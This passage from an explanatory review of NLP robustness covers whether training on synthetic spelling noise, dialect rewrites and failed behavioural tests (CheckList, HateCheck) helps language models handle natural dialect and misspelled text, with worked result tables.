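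The dialects, tasks and models all differ, but the main reason is probably how the speakers took part. The Indian English speakers only repaired sentences that a program had converted, and the program's rules leave vocabulary out, so the words stayed mostly the same. The AAVE speakers could rephrase a whole problem, and one of them turned an instruction to "encode" the answer into "wrap it up". Lin and colleagues found that words such as "up", "gon" and "gotta" distinguished the two versions best. These words predicted GPT-4o's losses somewhat better than 12 features that linguists had already documented (correlations of −0.32 and −0.26). A rule-based test is useful for finding which grammatical features cause errors, but its score isn't a safe lower bound for a dialect that also differs in vocabulary and phrasing.

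Even ReDial isn't natural variation in the strict sense, because its writers were asked to rewrite standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) distinguishes such material from text that speakers wrote in their dialect without being asked. Researchers can find unrequested dialect writing on social media, but *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) points out that its writers had some purpose other than talking to a chatbot. It may therefore not show how they would address one. A study with live users can observe this directly.

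### Coverage and cost

Critics reply that no collection can cover every dialect, platform and year. Faisal and colleagues found training data for only 20 of the 37 varieties in DialectBench's test of grammatical analysis. *DiaLLM* (2026) relies on a single existing resource for British, Indian and Australian English, with tests of sarcasm and sentiment. Researchers also can't always agree on what to collect. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), the categories of an automatic dialect identifier didn't match the dataset's division of Arabic by country. Ziems and colleagues warn that a fixed dataset soon goes out of date because speech keeps changing, and that it costs a lot to replace.

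Labeling the data adds to the expense of collecting it. Ryu and colleagues studied whether typos change a model's judgement of social bias in a text. They used text written by a language model because people often disagree about what position a real post takes, and they couldn't have separated those disagreements from the effect of the typos. Lin and colleagues could afford only one writer for each problem, and they didn't study training because large amounts of dialect data are hard to gather.

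The objection about coverage also applies to rules, because rules for a dialect depend on information from its speakers. In this case, the information came from interviews that linguists conducted and catalogued over decades. Ziems and colleagues say that no comparable catalogue exists for other languages. A useful test can also be small, which limits its cost. Thirteen people produced ReDial by rewriting problems with known answers, so nobody had to label the new versions.

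Checking text is much cheaper than writing it. For *DialectGen* (2025), a benchmark for systems that generate images and video from text, 17 dialect speakers judged 6,552 proposed prompts in just under 22 hours for a total of $327.60. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, at five cents apiece, and rejected 35.9 percent as unsuitable. However, checkers can't add words and phrases that the proposed prompts left out.

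These replies make a stronger case for collecting test data than for collecting training data. A thousand problems can reveal a gap of several points, but Srivastava and Chiang's results suggest that a model needs many times that number of sentences to learn new vocabulary.

### Using real text to steer artificial text

Some researchers therefore collect a little real language and use it to generate more. Hutsul, a dialect of Ukrainian, has few written sources. For *Vuyko Mistral* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o a book in the dialect and had it extract rules for sounds and grammar. They put these rules into a prompt for converting standard Ukrainian sentences into Hutsul, and kept the pairs in which the original and the conversion were similar enough. This added 52,142 pairs to their training data. This filter removes bad conversions, but it may also remove the sentences in which Hutsul differs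 most from the standard language.

*Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) shows how much a small sample of real speech can contribute. The researchers took typical dialect markers from recorded Korean conversations and inserted them into sentences written by a language model. They also varied the density of markers from sentence to sentence to match the real speech, because a fixed density would have made the text too uniform.

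At first, the dialect markers fitted far fewer of the model's sentences than sentences from real speech, because the model had written formal prose. In a small trial, asking it for spoken-style sentences raised the share that could take a marker from 39.0 to 79.6 percent of the rate in real speech. But even with markers inserted at every opportunity, the text was less dialectal than real speech because the list of markers was too short. Tripling the artificial examples from 8,600 to 26,600 clearly improved a model's ability to tell which region a sentence came from, but its comprehension of the dialect changed no more than it did between two training runs with different random seeds.

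## Does training on artificial variation carry over to natural variation?

Programs can quickly generate large numbers of misspelled sentences, but training on them helps users only if the model then copes better with what people actually write and say. Researchers first disagreed about this in machine translation, where two teams trained systems on random letter errors, tested them on largely the same human misspellings, and reached opposite conclusions about whether the training helped.

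### Two answers from machine translation

Both teams used BLEU, the overlap measure from the sign-language experiments. It measures what proportion of the output's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in a human translation. If a system writes "the doctor will phone tomorrow" and the translator wrote "the doctor will call tomorrow", four of the five words match, as do two of the four two-word runs, one of the three three-word runs and neither of the four-word runs. BLEU calculates these four proportions over the whole test set, takes their geometric mean and lowers the score if the output is too short.

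Belinkov and Bisk inserted human errors into transcripts of TED talks, changing about 40 percent of the words in the German test set. In German-to-English translation, the BLEU score of a system that builds its words from letter patterns fell from 34.8 to 14.0. The scores of two other systems fell to 12.7 and 10.7.

They then trained new systems on text with errors. One French system represented each word by the average of its letters' vectors, so the order of the letters made no difference to it. It scored 34.3 on clean text and 12.6 on text with natural errors. Training on keyboard typos raised the second score only to 13.2, while training on natural errors raised it to 27.5:

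keyboard typos: (13.2 − 12.6) / (34.3 − 12.6) ≈ 3% of the gap closed

natural errors: (27.5 − 12.6) / (34.3 − 12.6) ≈ 69% of the gap closed

Averaging letters is a crude design, and its German version did badly even on the keyboard typos it had trained on. But the stronger system, the one based on letter patterns, gave much the same answer. These are its German BLEU scores:

| Training text | Clean test | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
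|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 32.7 | 4.8 | 13.4 |
| Keyboard typos | 32.9 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Scrambled words and keyboard typos | 32.0 | 31.2 | 15.6 |
| Natural errors | 25.8 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| Scrambled words, typos and natural errors | 31.3 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

The system learned to handle the kinds of errors it was trained on and almost no others. Training on natural errors didn't help with keyboard typos either.

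The 34.6 in the table probably overstates how well the system would handle new misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk drew the errors for training and testing from the same list, which for German covered only 1,344 words with two or three misspellings each. A system could score well by memorizing those misspellings, which wouldn't help it with others. The training also lowered the score on clean text by nine points, perhaps because every word on the list was misspelled in the training set.

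Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the natural German errors by hand to see why training on artificial errors had prepared models so poorly for them. In 34 percent, the writer had spelled the word as it sounds, as in "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem". In another 32 percent, a letter was missing, as in "erfaren" for "erfahren". The artificial errors reproduced neither pattern, because they only rearranged letters or replaced one with its neighbour on the keyboard, which never changes a word's length.

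Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, used a more varied mixture of errors. They left 60 percent of the training words unchanged, deleted a letter in 10 percent, inserted a random letter in 10 percent, replaced a letter in 10 percent and swapped two neighbouring letters in 10 percent. They generated new errors on every pass through the training data, so the same misspelling seldom recurred. The system never trained on the human errors used in the test.

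| Source language | Test words with an error | Trained on clean text | Trained with noise | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | None | 34.2 | 33.5 | |
| German | 2.4% | 32.7 | 33.0 | 15% |
| German | 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 | 54% |
| German | 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 | 50% |
| French | 53.7% | 11.5 | 19.4 | 28% |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.6 | 18.9 | 21% |

When the text had as many natural errors as the list allowed, training on random errors recovered half of what the German system had lost. This is good evidence that random errors can prepare a system for human ones, but weaker evidence that users would notice the improvement. When one word in forty had an error, close to the rate Peters and Martins found in Reddit posts, the German system gained 0.2 points, and it lost 0.7 on clean text.

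### Which errors did the work

Karpukhin and colleagues also trained German systems with one kind of edit at a time, and with each kind left out in turn. On a test set with the maximum number of natural errors, the system trained without noise scored 12.5, and the system trained with all four kinds of edit scored 23.3.

| Edit | Trained with this edit only | Trained with the other three |
|---|---|---|
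| Deletion | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| Insertion | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| Replacement | 12.0 | 20.2 |
| Swap | 14.0 | 23.1 |

Deletion helped most on its own, and leaving it out hurt performance most. Insertion came second in both comparisons. Adding swaps to the other three gave almost no further benefit.

Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that this has to do with how their network recognises words, which is by patterns of letters at particular distances from each other. A deleted or inserted letter shifts every letter after it, so a network trained on such shifts should rely less on exact positions. Belinkov and Bisk's sample of errors suggests a simpler reason, which is that people often leave letters out. Both explanations may be right.

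This explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Belinkov and Bisk tried edits similar to replacing and swapping letters, which helped little or not at all when Karpukhin and colleagues used each alone. But the studies also differ in the type of network and in the amount of noise, since Belinkov and Bisk altered most of the words they could. The amount of noise also differs among Karpukhin and colleagues' own runs. The single-edit runs changed 10 percent of the training words, compared with 40 percent for the full mixture, so part of the mixture's advantage may come from having more errors rather than more kinds of error.

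### Reddit posts

The same training did not clearly improve translation of real social-media text. On Reddit posts, the score of Karpukhin and colleagues' system fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. Training on letter errors does not prepare a system for the vocabulary, grammar and style of such posts, and even their unusual spellings can be far from the standard form. For example, shortening the French word "catholique" to "catho" drops five letters at once, whereas the training errors dropped only one.

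Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, tried to imitate Reddit more closely. They took a French-to-English system trained on European Parliament proceedings and trained it further on 100,000 altered sentences from the same source. In one version, a program added or dropped letters and inserted stray function words, swear words and emoticons, at rates based on what other researchers had found in Reddit posts. In the other, they translated each French sentence into English and back, using systems that could be set to write in the style of Reddit with a tag.

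| Altered sentences | BLEU on Reddit posts | After further training on real posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 23.7 |
| Errors inserted by rule | 13.5 | 25.1 |
| Back-translation | 18.7 | 24.8 |
| Back-translation with Reddit tag | 20.5 | 25.8 |

Inserting errors by rule made the system slightly worse, although the types and rates of error came from Reddit. The rules put swear words in random positions, which people don't do. Back-translation with the tag raised the score by six points, and Vaibhav and colleagues stress that they did not train the French-to-English system on any Reddit posts.

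But the systems that produced the altered sentences were trained on about 19,000 real Reddit posts with professional translations, so the gain still depended on real data. Training directly on those posts worked better (23.7). The artificial sentences were useful as a supplement, since back-translation with the tag followed by the real posts reached 25.8. However, imitating the style may have contributed little to that improvement, because the rule-made errors, which hurt when used alone, also led to a better final score than the real posts alone.

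### Letter errors as practice for dialects

Some of the largest gains from training on random typos come on dialects, even though dialect spellings are regular and aren't mistakes. In *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer Between Closely Related Languages by Injecting Character-Level Noise*, Aepli and Sennrich (2021) trained a German BERT model to label the part of speech of each word, using only standard German, and tested it on Swiss German. Putting a random letter error into 15 percent of the words in the training sentences raised its accuracy from 50.7 percent to 72.8 percent.

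The errors appear to have made the model less likely to assume that an unknown word is a name, an adjective or a foreign word. The model trained without noise tended to make this assumption, which is sensible in standard German. But in Swiss German, even the most common words look unfamiliar. For example, the article "d" ("the") occurs in the German training text only as part of French phrases, so the model trained without noise labelled it as foreign. After training with noise, which could make any word look strange, the model paid more attention to the neighbouring words and recognised the article more often.

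Real dialect text helped about as much as the noise. Continued pre-training on Swiss German web text, which needs no labels, raised the German model's accuracy from 50.7 to 72.1 percent. Combining this pre-training with the noise raised it to 82.1 percent.

Short commands gave similar results. In *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects*, Srivastava and Chiang (2023) trained a German model to recognise what a user wants from requests such as "Remind me to wake up around 6 am tomorrow". They added a second copy of the training data with one letter error in every word. Accuracy rose from 74.9 to 94.6 percent on Swiss German and from 59.5 to 90.4 percent on South Tyrolean German, and it didn't fall on standard German.

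The method did not help a Romanian model identify the topics of Moldovan news articles, or a model trained on tweets from Spain identify the sentiment of Latin American tweets. The researchers argue that noise helps when a few recognisable words are enough to determine the answer and the dialect shares most of its vocabulary with the standard language. The request "wake me at six" contains such words, and a Swiss German speaker would mostly spell them differently rather than use different words.

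### How much of the gain is only more text

Few of these experiments separate the effect of the noise from the effect of additional training. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, do so for continued pre-training, and on a larger model. They started from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and compared six conditions:

- The base model received no further training.
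- The clean-text model trained on ordinary web text in German, Italian or Arabic.
- For letter noise, a program put one random letter error into a varying share of the words, a quarter on average.
- For alternative splits, the text stayed the same but the tokenizer sometimes broke words into smaller pieces than usual.
- For token replacement, a program exchanged 5 percent of the tokens for random ones.
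- For sound rules, a program changed spellings to follow typical differences in pronunciation between a standard language and its dialects, such as "höuta" for "heute" ("today").

In the last four conditions, about half of the documents stayed unaltered. After the extra training, Srivastava and Chiang froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its internal vectors, using only examples in the standard language. They then tested the classifier on examples in dialect. The table shows the scores averaged over each language's dialects. The scores for intent, topic and sentiment are accuracies. Those for names and slots (details such as the time in a reminder) are F1 scores, which balance missed items against false ones.

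| Task | Base | Clean text | Letter noise | Alternative splits | Token replacement | Sound rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German: intent | 61.1 | 65.4 | 71.2 | 63.3 | 64.1 | 67.4 |
| German: slots | 14.7 | 16.1 | 18.7 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 16.9 |
| German: names | 42.7 | 42.7 | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 45.1 |
| Italian: intent | 70.4 | 74.1 | 76.5 | 72.7 | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| Italian: slots | 18.1 | 20.2 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 21.1 | 19.5 |
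| Italian: names | 51.6 | 54.5 | 55.6 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 51.6 |
| Arabic: topic | 73.9 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 76.4 |
| Arabic: sentiment | 54.5 | 59.1 | 59.3 | 59.4 | 58.7 | 59.0 |
| Arabic: names | 50.3 | 54.0 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 53.5 | 50.1 |
| Average gain over base | | +2.8 | +4.3 | +2.2 | +2.8 | +2.7 |

Srivastava and Chiang report that further training beat the base model in 43 of 45 comparisons, and they present this as evidence that training on perturbed text reliably improves robustness to dialect. But nine of the 45 comparisons concern clean text, which contains no perturbations. The last row, which is a crude average because it mixes two kinds of score, shows how much this matters:

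clean text: 25.6 points over nine tasks, or 2.8 per task

letter noise: 38.9 points over nine tasks, or 4.3 per task

About two thirds of the gain from letter noise would therefore have come from ordinary web text, and the noise itself added 1.5 points. The other three perturbations did no better than clean text on average. The four kinds of perturbation beat the clean-text model in only 17 of 36 comparisons, and seven of those were for letter noise.

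The advantage of training on letter noise over clean text also varied by language. It averaged 3.8 points in German and 0.7 in Italian, while in Arabic clean text was slightly better. The advantage was clearest on Swiss German requests, where training on clean text lowered accuracy from 53.0 to 51.9 percent and training on letter noise raised it to 60.0 percent.

A smaller check with Qwen2, another model with 7 billion parameters, is more favourable to noise. Across six German and Arabic tasks, training on clean text lowered dialect scores by 2.4 points on average, while training on text with letter noise raised them by 2.4. Qwen2 had been trained on much more multilingual text than Llama 2, so it may have had little left to learn from clean web pages. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and most of the loss from clean text comes from a 13-point drop on one task, recognising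 names in Egyptian Arabic.

Both models were old by 2026. Srivastava and Chiang tested a classifier attached to a frozen model, and they acknowledge that this doesn't show how such training would affect a model's answers in conversation.

### What changes inside the model

Clean text and letter noise also seem to help in different ways. Srivastava and Chiang took two measurements. The first is how well the model predicts a text, in bits per character:

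bits per character = −log₂(probability the model gives to the text) / number of characters

A lower value means a better fit. The second is the cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for a standard sentence and for its dialect version, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction.

Training on clean German text lowered the bits per character for dialect from 3.6 to 3.3 and raised the similarity from 0.78 to 0.85. Letter noise lowered the bits per character about as much, to 3.2, but raised the similarity further, to 0.90. Across dialects, the gains from clean text correlated with better fit, meaning fewer bits per character (r = 0.38), and had no clear relation to similarity. The gains from letter noise correlated strongly with increased similarity (r = 0.81) but not with fit (r = 0.01). The sound rules behaved like letter noise, while alternative splits and token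 replacement behaved like clean text.

This fits the idea that letter noise teaches a model to treat different spellings of a sentence alike, whereas clean text only makes it better at the language. The correlation of 0.81 is weaker evidence than its size suggests, though. Measuring similarity requires the same sentences in both varieties, and Srivastava and Chiang had those for only 11 dialects, seven of them Arabic. Arabic similarity was already 0.989 before any training, so the correlation may partly reflect a difference between German, which had room to improve, and Arabic, which had hardly any.

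They also found that on most tasks, the models corrected far more mistakes than they introduced. For example, the base model classified the South Tyrolean request "stell an Wecker af 10 in der friah" ("set an alarm for 10 in the morning") as a restaurant booking, while the model trained with letter noise correctly classified it as a request to set an alarm. In slot filling, however, all five kinds of further training made more individual word labels wrong than they corrected, even though the F1 scores went up.

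### Artificial dialect speech

Speech recognition has to handle a dialect's sounds as well as its words. Mitsumori, Mizumoto and Fujita (2026), in *Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation*, aimed to train a model to translate spoken dialect into English without using dialect recordings. They used a language model to rewrite standard transcripts in dialect and a synthetic voice built for the standard language to read them aloud, so the resulting speech had dialect wording in a standard accent.

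As a control, they trained another version on the same amount of synthetic speech that kept the original standard wording. They also trained every version on real standard speech and tested it on recordings of real dialect speakers. The scores are in BLEU.

| Synthetic speech added | German | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.37 | 24.21 | 11.61 |
| Standard wording | 31.57 | 25.38 | 11.72 |
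| Dialect wording | 32.47 | 26.24 | 11.67 |

In German, synthetic speech with dialect wording raised the score by ten points compared with no synthetic speech. About nine of those points came from having more speech of any kind, and the dialect wording itself added 0.9. That 0.9-point difference was statistically significant, as was a similar one in Japanese. Without the control, the dialect wording would have seemed to account for all ten points.

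In Chinese, the dialect wording had no noticeable effect. Mitsumori and colleagues point out that Chinese dialects are written in the same characters as the standard language, and these don't show dialect pronunciation. The synthetic voice therefore read the dialect text with standard pronunciation, and the audio hardly differed from ordinary Mandarin. Having the model write out the sentence in standard Chinese before translating it did help, raising the score to 16.37.

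The remaining Japanese mistakes came from dialect words and accents that the artificial speech lacked. The model missed "gameru", a word for "pick up" in the Kanazawa dialect, because the language model that rewrote the transcripts had never used it. It also missed the ordinary word "aka" ("red") when a speaker from Tsugaru pronounced it with the local accent.

If the synthetic voice has the right accent, the benefit can be larger. *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026) adapted a voice to an accent using a few real recordings, then trained a speech recogniser on 500 synthetic utterances. The share of words transcribed wrongly fell from 25.4 to 18.9 percent for one speaker of Indian English, who was not the speaker the voice imitated. Training on real recordings reduced it to 12.2 percent. Across six speakers of Indian and Korean English, synthetic speech produced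 between half and five sixths of the improvement that real speech did.

### What has to match

Artificial edits carry over when they disturb the model's input in the way that natural variation does. For text, the relevant disturbance is often the way words break into tokens. Blaschke, Schütze and Plank (2023), in *Does Manipulating Tokenization Aid Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, measured this directly:

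split-word difference = |share of training words that the tokenizer splits − share of dialect words that it splits|

Dialect words usually break up more often than standard ones, and adding letter errors to the training text makes its words break up more often too. Blaschke and colleagues trained models to label parts of speech in standard languages, with errors in up to 95 percent of the words, and tested them on dialects and related languages. For most combinations of language and model, accuracy was highest when the split-word difference was small. Whether the training text and the dialect had the same tokens in common was a much poorer guide. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

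| Trained on | Tested on | Model | No noise | 15% | 55% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Alsatian | German BERT | 44 | 71 | 77 | 77 |
| Standard Arabic | Egyptian Arabic | AraBERT | 67 | 70 | 62 | 50 |
| Finnish | Savonian Finnish | XLM-R | 81 | 84 | 85 | 83 |
| Norwegian (Bokmål) | West Norwegian | XLM-R | 67 | 62 | 60 | 57 |

No single amount of noise suits every language. Alsatian gained more than 30 points, Egyptian Arabic gained a little and then lost a lot, and West Norwegian lost from the start. The Finnish result is a reason not to rely too heavily on the measure, because XLM-R, a multilingual model, doesn't split Finnish dialect words more often than standard ones, yet noise still helped. Aepli and Sennrich's explanation, that noise teaches a model to rely on context when a word looks strange, may apply to Finnish.

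The same idea helps explain the uneven results of 2026. Llama 2's tokenizer splits standard Arabic almost into single letters, with 5.43 tokens per word, compared with 5.46 for Arabic dialects and 5.48 for Arabic with letter errors. The noise could therefore hardly change how words were split, and it gave no benefit over clean text. In German, where noise helped most, both dialect spellings and letter errors increase the number of tokens. Italian dialects are split even more than German ones, but the noise helped less with them, probably because they also use different words. Artificial typos also don't resemble the fillers and run-on sentences of dictated speech. Hu and colleagues found that even training on artificial speech-like questions did little to help Llama 3.1 with such speech.

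The edits don't have to resemble the dialect. Srivastava and Chiang based their sound rules on knowledge of real dialects, but random letter errors did better on eight of the nine tasks. Aepli and Sennrich also tried more linguistically realistic replacements, which made little difference. Realism mattered more in the translation experiments, where leaving deletions out of the edits removed most of the benefit.

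A developer can compute the split-word difference before training, using only a tokenizer and a sample of unlabelled dialect text. Blaschke and colleagues suggest choosing the amount of noise that minimises this difference, though they warn that it won't always be the best amount. The developer still needs natural test data to learn whether the training worked. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), a speech recogniser got 2.1 percent of words wrong on synthetic children's voices and 16.4 percent wrong on real children's voices.

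## Does training on failed tests teach the capability or only the test?

The cases a model fails in a behavioural test are useful training data because they are inputs with known answers. But a model trained on them may learn to recognise the test sentences without learning the capability they were written to check, so passing the test afterwards may not show that it has that capability.

The imaginary hotel chain's classifier misread all six sentences of the form "I can't say I like the room." Suppose the developer adds them to the training data. The classifier could learn that "can't say I" marks a negative message, and it would then pass the test. But it might still misread "I wouldn't call the room clean", and it would probably misread "I can't say I have any complaints".

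### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, trained models on failed tests to find out why they had failed. They took a model trained on an ordinary dataset, trained it further on a small number of examples from a stress test, and then measured its accuracy on new examples from both sources. The name comes from the comparison with a patient who receives a small dose of a pathogen. Each of three outcomes points to a different cause:

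- The stress-test score rises to about the level of the ordinary score, which stays high. The model was able to learn what the test required, so its original training data probably lacked suitable examples.
- Neither score changes much. The weakness probably lies in the model, which can't adapt even when it sees examples.
- The ordinary score falls, whatever happens to the stress-test score. Something in the stress test conflicts with the ordinary data, such as a different mix of labels or a shortcut that works only on the test.

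They tried this on five of the inference tests that Naik and colleagues published in 2018, using two models that predate BERT. All three outcomes occurred. On the tests that add "and true is true" or "and false is not true" to a sentence, training one of the models on just 100 examples closed more than 90 percent of the gap without hurting its performance on ordinary data.

With 100 training examples, the same model closed the whole gap on the test of quantities, but its ordinary accuracy fell substantially. It had hardly learned arithmetic from so few examples. In 35 percent of the test's items, the hypothesis contained "more than" or "less than", and 95 percent of those items were labeled "neutral". A program with three simple rules of this kind got over 80 percent of the test right.

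Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that training on misspellings did not improve either model much, even the one with a component that reads words letter by letter. By their reasoning, the fault lay in the models. But they acknowledge that the amount of training could affect their conclusions, and the models may have been trained on too few misspellings. In German translation, Karpukhin and colleagues closed about half of the gap on human misspellings by putting errors into 40 percent of all training words.

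Even the first outcome is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new examples also ended in "and true is true". A model could close the gap by learning to ignore those four words, which would show that the fault was easy to repair, but not that the model could now handle other irrelevant remarks.

*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) repeated the procedure on statements about tables, using the large version of RoBERTa, a model with better pretraining. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved accuracy on the difficult altered statements but still lowered it on the original test sets.

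### Holding back whole classes of behaviour

To find out whether a model has learned more than the form of a test, researchers have to test it on behaviours it was not trained on. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) did this with the CheckList suites for three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognising duplicate Quora questions, and finding the answer to a question in a SQuAD passage.

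Each suite has several classes, such as negation, which correspond roughly to CheckList's capabilities. A class contains several behaviours, and each behaviour has many test cases. If the hotel chain trained its classifier on "I can't say I like the staff", it could test what the model had learned at three distances:

| Test material | Example |
|---|---|
| New case of a behaviour seen in training | I can't say I recommend the food. |
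| Unseen behaviour from a class seen in training | I thought the room would be awful, but it wasn't. |
| Unseen class | The room was lovley. |

Luz de Araujo and Roth withheld each behaviour in turn, trained a BERT model on the others and tested it on the withheld one. They then did the same with whole classes of behaviours.

They needed a different loss for each type of CheckList test. Minimum functionality tests have known answers, so the ordinary loss, −log p(y | x), works for them. For an invariance test with original input x and altered input x′, they used

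invariance loss = −sum over all answers a of p(a | x) × log p(a | x′)

This falls as the two predictions become more similar. It reaches zero only if the model gives the same answer to both inputs with complete certainty, and that answer doesn't have to be right.

For a directional test, the loss depends on how far the output has moved in the wrong direction:

directional loss = −log(1 − movement in the wrong direction)

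Adding a complaint to one hotel message raised its positive-sentiment score from 0.70 to 0.83. The score should not have risen, so the 0.13 increase gives a loss of −ln(1 − 0.13), or about 0.14. If the score had stayed the same or fallen, the loss would have been zero. The sentiment model learned almost nothing from some of these tests, because they required that an edit not raise its confidence, which already averaged 0.97 and had little room to rise.

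### How a model can pass the suite and fail the task

In reading comprehension, the model's answers exactly matched the reference wording on 84.6 percent of ordinary SQuAD questions. After further training on the test suite alone, that share fell to 3.8 percent, although the model now passed around 90 percent of new cases of the behaviours it had trained on.

A developer who looked only at the test suite would have considered this a success. Luz de Araujo and Roth therefore combined the two results in a harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low:

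combined score = 2 × pass rate × ordinary score / (pass rate + ordinary score)

For the untreated model, this gives 2 × 56.3 × 84.6 / (56.3 + 84.6), or 67.6. The table shows the results of adding the suite in different ways.

| Training | Ordinary questions | Combined score, seen behaviours | Combined score, unseen behaviours | Combined score, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 84.6 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 67.6 |
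| Ordinary data, then suite | 3.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Ordinary data and suite mixed | 85.5 | 91.4 | 66.5 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary data, then the mixture | 83.4 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 |

The untreated model trained on none of the behaviours, so it has the same score in all three columns.

Mixing in ordinary data prevented the collapse, and the combined score on seen behaviours rose to 91.4. Converted back into pass rates, the results were a rise from 56 to 98 percent on behaviours the model had trained on and a fall from 56 to about 52 percent on unseen classes. Almost all of the apparent improvement was therefore on behaviours in the training data.

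The collapse came from the invariance tests. Luz de Araujo and Roth read the answers of some of the models trained only on the suite and found that these models often returned the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing. Adding a typo to the question doesn't change such an answer, so it passes an invariance test. The models answered this way only on invariance tests and ordinary questions. They scored almost perfectly on the minimum functionality tests, where a wrong answer increased the loss.

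The models could probably tell the two kinds of test apart by the source of their passages. The invariance tests alter questions from SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, while the minimum functionality tests use templates about invented people, such as Maria the intern. A model that answers the templated questions correctly but returns a full stop for every Wikipedia passage will pass both kinds of test, because its answer to an altered question never changes, and will fail nearly every real question.

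A sentiment model trained only on invariance and directional tests learned a similar solution. It labelled 95 percent of ordinary film reviews negative, though only 47 percent were, and labelled nearly every minimum functionality test positive. Sadanandan and Behzadan's medical model failed in the same way when trained on consistency alone. Training on typos and paraphrases therefore needs correct answers as well as a penalty for inconsistency.

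### Why sentiment analysis did better

The results for the other two tasks were more encouraging. The next table shows combined scores for the mixture of ordinary data and suite. The last column is based on 24 runs per task, which paired three ways of adding the suite with eight training methods, most of them meant to reduce overfitting.

| Task | Untreated | Seen behaviours | Unseen behaviours | Unseen classes | Runs that beat the untreated model on unseen classes |
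|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 94.2 | 91.0 | 80.1 | 20 of 24 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.0 | 77.9 | 72.6 | 7 of 24 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 91.4 | 66.5 | 64.4 | 0 of 24 |

In sentiment analysis, training on the suite clearly helped with classes of tests the model hadn't trained on, and the best run gained almost 13 points. Part of this gain probably has little to do with the capabilities. The original model had learned from film reviews labelled only positive or negative, but the suite contains airline tweets and also requires a neutral label. A prediction counts as neutral only when the model's probability for "positive" lies between one third and two thirds, which is rare for a model with an average confidence of 0.97. Training on one class of tests could teach the model to use the neutral label and to read airline tweets, and both would help with every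 other class. Luz de Araujo and Roth don't measure how much of the gain comes from this.

A model can learn fewer general lessons of this kind from reading comprehension tests. One test requires it to work out who "she" refers to, another to distinguish "former" from "latter", and a third to find the person who is not an intern. Training on one doesn't obviously help with the others.

In detecting duplicate questions, learning one behaviour could damage a related one. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not. Because the templates are nearly identical, a model trained only on the first kind of pair can learn that swapped names always mean "duplicate". It can then fail every case of the second kind, doing worse than a model trained on neither.

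Luz de Araujo and Roth don't recommend training on behavioural tests with the methods available at the time. The most dependable approach was to train on ordinary data first and then on a mixture of ordinary data and tests. This lowered scores on ordinary data by an average of 0.5 to 1.7 points across the eight methods, depending on the task.

### When every misspelled example is hateful

An earlier experiment shows that training on spelling tests can make a model worse at handling spelling. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) fine-tuned BERT on tweets labelled as hateful or not, then on part of HateCheck, the template-based test suite for hate speech detectors. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), who introduced the suite in *HateCheck*, chose the 29 behaviours it tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing people who work on online hate.

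The extra training improved accuracy on unseen behaviours and improved it more on unseen target groups, plausibly because HateCheck inserts the names of different groups into the same templates. Accuracy on unseen classes fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Performance on ordinary tweets became significantly worse.

To see what had gone wrong, Luz de Araujo and Roth looked at the tweets for which the model's output had changed most. In one, somebody asked for a scholarship and put spaces between the letters of most words. The model gave the tweet a 98 percent probability of being harmless before the extra training and 1 percent afterwards. HateCheck tests five kinds of unusual spelling, including added spaces, and every example of them is hateful. Its designers wanted to know whether a detector would still recognise hate in disguised spelling, which didn't require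 harmless examples. But training on these examples teaches a model that odd spelling is a sign of hate.

The training did partly work, because the model learned to recognise a tweet with a misspelled slur as hateful, which it had previously missed. A developer could try to keep that benefit by adding harmless sentences with the same misspellings to the training data. Luz de Araujo and Roth suggest investigating whether invariance tests would help, since these compare two spellings of one text and don't tie unusual spelling to a label.

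### Edits that flip the label

Counterfactual data augmentation is a more systematic attempt to stop models from learning such shortcuts. People change as little of the text as possible to make the opposite label correct, whereas ordinary augmentation changes the text and keeps the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to do this with film reviews and with sentence pairs for inference. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

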